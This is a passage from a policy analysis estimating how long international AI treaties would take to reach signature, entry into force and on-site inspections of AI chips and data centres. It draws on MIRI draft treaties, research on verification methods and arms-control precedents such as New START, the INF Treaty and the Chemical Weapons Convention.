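These estimates come from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) publication by Scher and Thiergart, who have low confidence in most of them. The estimates assume political support comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the work would probably take longer under ordinary budgets and procurement. They also count time only from when the work is funded. A 2024 estimate for secure chip mechanisms was two to five years, but in 2025 Scher and three other MIRI researchers knew of no significant progress since then.

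Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reach a similar view of what is ready. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data travelling between chips
- sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

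The last three methods need little new technology, but their reliability is uncertain. Whistleblower programmes, for example, depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to those responsible. A determined government could probably get around the first three until engineers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues expect that the six methods could eventually give states confidence in one another's compliance, but they say many of the technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

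Inspections under an early agreement could therefore leave important questions unanswered. For example, inspectors could confirm that a known data centre holds 50,000 chips well before they could prove what all of those chips were used for in the previous week.

### The draft treaties and their missing clause

The most detailed proposal for AI inspections comes from MIRI, a California organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with commentary. The articles would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would cover models slightly smaller than some that were near the state of the art in 2025.

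The draft has no entry-into-force clause. It doesn't specify how many states must ratify, which ones must, or whether a waiting period follows, although several of its deadlines run from entry into force. Within 120 days, each party would have to move all clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each party would also have to submit a register of the chips' locations and serial numbers and update it every 90 days.

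Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty without a clause on its entry into force takes effect only when all the negotiating states have consented to be bound, unless they agree otherwise. That is the natural rule for a treaty between the United States and China, but if fifty governments negotiated the text, it would let any one of them block the treaty from entering into force.

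The same group's appendix sets out a timetable for finding and monitoring the clusters. The deadlines make sense given how fast each cluster could break the ban. Under the draft's assumptions, an H100 performs just under 10^15 operations a second, so N chips would need about 11,700/N days to reach 10^24 operations.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach the training limit | Deadline for monitoring |
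|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The appendix's two-year deadline for the smallest clusters conflicts with the 120 days in the draft article. Two years is more realistic, since clusters of fewer than 100 chips will probably be quite difficult to find, according to the commentary.

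The calculation also shows why occasional visits would not be enough. New START's 18 inspections a year suited missiles that took years to build, but a data centre with 10,000 chips could finish a prohibited run in about two days. Scher and colleagues therefore propose continuous monitoring, which is closer to the permanent American presence at Votkinsk. If inspectors could not verify how chips were being used, the owners would have to switch them off.

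The draft handles some problems better than the NPT did. Its technical body could update inspection methods without a new treaty if neither the United States nor China objected. But the two countries would initially be the only members of the council that approves challenge inspections, and its decisions require consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not let a country do this.

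*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, proposes a broader arrangement under a new international agency. A majority of the agency's 15-state council could approve a challenge inspection, which would remove the veto over inspections. Neither draft specifies how the treaty would enter into force or provides for a preparatory commission, though the first calls for governments to start tracking chips and training staff in advance.

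### Three dated scenarios

The scenarios below assume that talks begin on 1 January 2027, though no government has announced this. The dates show when an AI agreement would reach each stage if it took as long as a particular precedent did, but they are not predictions.

| Scenario | Signature | Entry into force | First inspection | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral, with preparation | March 2028 | August 2028 | September 2028 | January 2030 |
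| Multilateral, with a new agency | March 2030 | March 2032 | April 2032 | March 2035 |
| Veto for named states | March 2030 | No date | No date | No date |

In the **bilateral scenario with preparation**, the United States and China have already accepted inspection in principle when talks begin. They sign an agreement 14 months later, about as long as the United States and the Soviet Union took after the Reykjavik summit. Ratification takes 176 days and the first inspection follows 30 days later, as under the INF Treaty. Both governments start training inspectors and developing equipment in January 2027. Full coverage, which means that inspectors can check how the chips in large data centres are being used, assumes three years of work on secure processors that can be added to existing chips.

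If an AI agreement took as long as New START, which needed 742 days from the launch of talks to the first inspection, its first inspection would come in January 2029. The assumed start of talks is more doubtful, because the superpowers took years to get that far and China has never accepted inspections of its nuclear forces.

A **multilateral agreement with a new agency** would take 3.2 years to sign, the average in Guest's data for security agreements proposed by a great power. It would take another 721 days to enter into force, the estimated median for the ten treaties compared earlier. If a preparatory commission trains inspectors in the meantime and the treaty text includes the inspection rules, the first inspection would come 33 days after entry into force, matching the earliest under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Full coverage would take about 1,100 days from entry into force, as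 it did under that convention when American commercial plants are included.

If the middle step took 196 days, as it did for the Paris Agreement, the first inspection would take place around the end of October 2030. If it took 1,567 days, as it did for the chemical convention, the first inspection would take place in August 2034. Leaving the inspection terms to be settled later, as happened with the NPT, would add almost two years to any of these dates.

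**Veto for named states.** In this scenario, governments sign the same multilateral text in March 2030, but it requires ratification by every country with an important AI or chip industry, and one of them refuses. There is no way to calculate when the treaty would enter into force. If the delay were as long as the test ban treaty's has been so far, it would still not be in force in May 2060.

A clause that requires every named state to ratify is risky when the list is long, even if each government is willing. Suppose each state has a 90 per cent chance of ratifying within five years and they decide independently. The chance that all n states ratify in that time is then 0.9^n, which is 81 per cent for two states, 35 per cent for ten and about 1 per cent for 44. Real governments influence one another, so the true figures could be higher or lower, but a longer list still gives more governments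 the power to block the treaty.

The test ban's signatories could at least build a monitoring network without the treaty entering into force. An AI agreement would benefit less from such a network, because satellites and electricity records can reveal a very large data centre but not which model it is training.

### The UN's one-year call and the pace of AI

On 23 November 2026 the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A political declaration by November 2027 is feasible. The interim nuclear deal with Iran took effect 57 days after governments agreed on it, though inspectors were already in the country.

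Ratifying a treaty and starting inspections by then would require exceptional speed. Even if inspections began 206 days after signature, as they did under the INF Treaty, governments would have to finish the inspection rules and sign the treaty by 1 May 2027, less than five months from now.

AI companies are working to shorter timetables. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026). In the bilateral scenario, the agreement would be signed that same month, and the first inspection would follow half a year later. In the multilateral scenario, inspectors would arrive four years after OpenAI's target date.

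Delay also makes the inspectors' task harder. According to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues, better methods cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that required 10,000 chips in January 2027 could be trained in the same time with about 1,500 chips by the first inspection in the bilateral scenario, and with about 30 by the first inspection in the multilateral scenario. Inspectors would have a fair chance of finding 1,500 chips in one place, but 30 could fit in an ordinary office building.

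That calculation assumes a historical average will continue, which it may not. The MIRI draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, but only once the agreement took effect. An early limit on large training runs is therefore worth more than the same limit several years later.

The delay between signature and inspection is itself a risk. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and that the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months. The INF Treaty took almost seven months to go from signature to inspection. In that time, a government could build a new data centre, and the leading country could lose its whole lead if it stopped while its rival continued. Applying the limits provisionally from signature and freezing new construction would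 reduce the danger, as long as each side could see that the other had stopped.

### The case that alarm would shorten the wait

Most intervals in the scenarios come from periods when governments did not think a catastrophe was imminent. A serious AI accident or attack could change that. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that severe threats can produce deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals.

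Governments acted quickly in both cases. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, and brought it into force 66 days later. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which required every member state to act against the financing of terrorism and did not need ratification.

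Neither measure created on-site inspections, however. The three governments had argued for years about how to inspect underground nuclear tests, and they reached agreement in 1963 by leaving those tests out of the ban. Alarm helped them sign quickly partly because they had dropped the tests that were hardest to verify. Frightened leaders might similarly agree within weeks to limit the largest AI training runs but postpone inspections.

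Alarm would speed up an agreement more if the technical work were already finished. Governments could then sign a prepared text, apply it provisionally and send trained inspectors to data centres they had already identified. Without that preparation, leaders could shorten the negotiations and ratification debates but would still have to wait for engineers to build and test the equipment. AI systems might speed up some of the engineering, but the two governments would still need time to confirm that the equipment had no hidden flaws, especially if AI had designed it.

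Guest also says that leaders who are desperate to reduce a danger may still negotiate slowly, because they want to learn which restrictions would work before they commit.

### The case that AI is harder to inspect

Missiles are easier to monitor because they are large and few factories make them. AI is comparable in one respect, since its supply of chips also depends on few factories. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors at those plants could track new chips from the time they are made. Guest expected the difficulty of verifying AI to lengthen negotiations only slightly, and noted that rules based on computing power avoid some of the problems of rules based on software.

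The chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. The MIRI group estimates that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, so even an honest Chinese declaration might be incomplete. The United States would have to decide whether chips missing from the declaration were evidence of cheating or of a black market.

A government could also spread a secret training run across many sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each. Each centre would use about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so electricity use alone would not reveal such a site. Splitting the work would make training less efficient, but a government willing to break a treaty could probably afford the extra cost.

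The MIRI draft concentrates on training because, in mid-2025, it did not consider existing models obviously capable of speeding up dangerous research substantially. That may change. If finished models can do much of the work of improving AI, inspectors will also have to check how companies use them, which would require far more intrusive access than counting chips or blocking large training runs.

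Some estimates of how soon equipment could be ready may therefore be for an easier task than the one inspectors will face. The difficulty of inspecting AI is more likely to delay full coverage than the first visit. Soon after an agreement took effect, a team could count the chips in a declared data centre and confirm that machines were switched off. Governments that wanted reliable limits before better tools existed would have to keep many chips idle, at a cost that would grow as more businesses came to depend on those chips.
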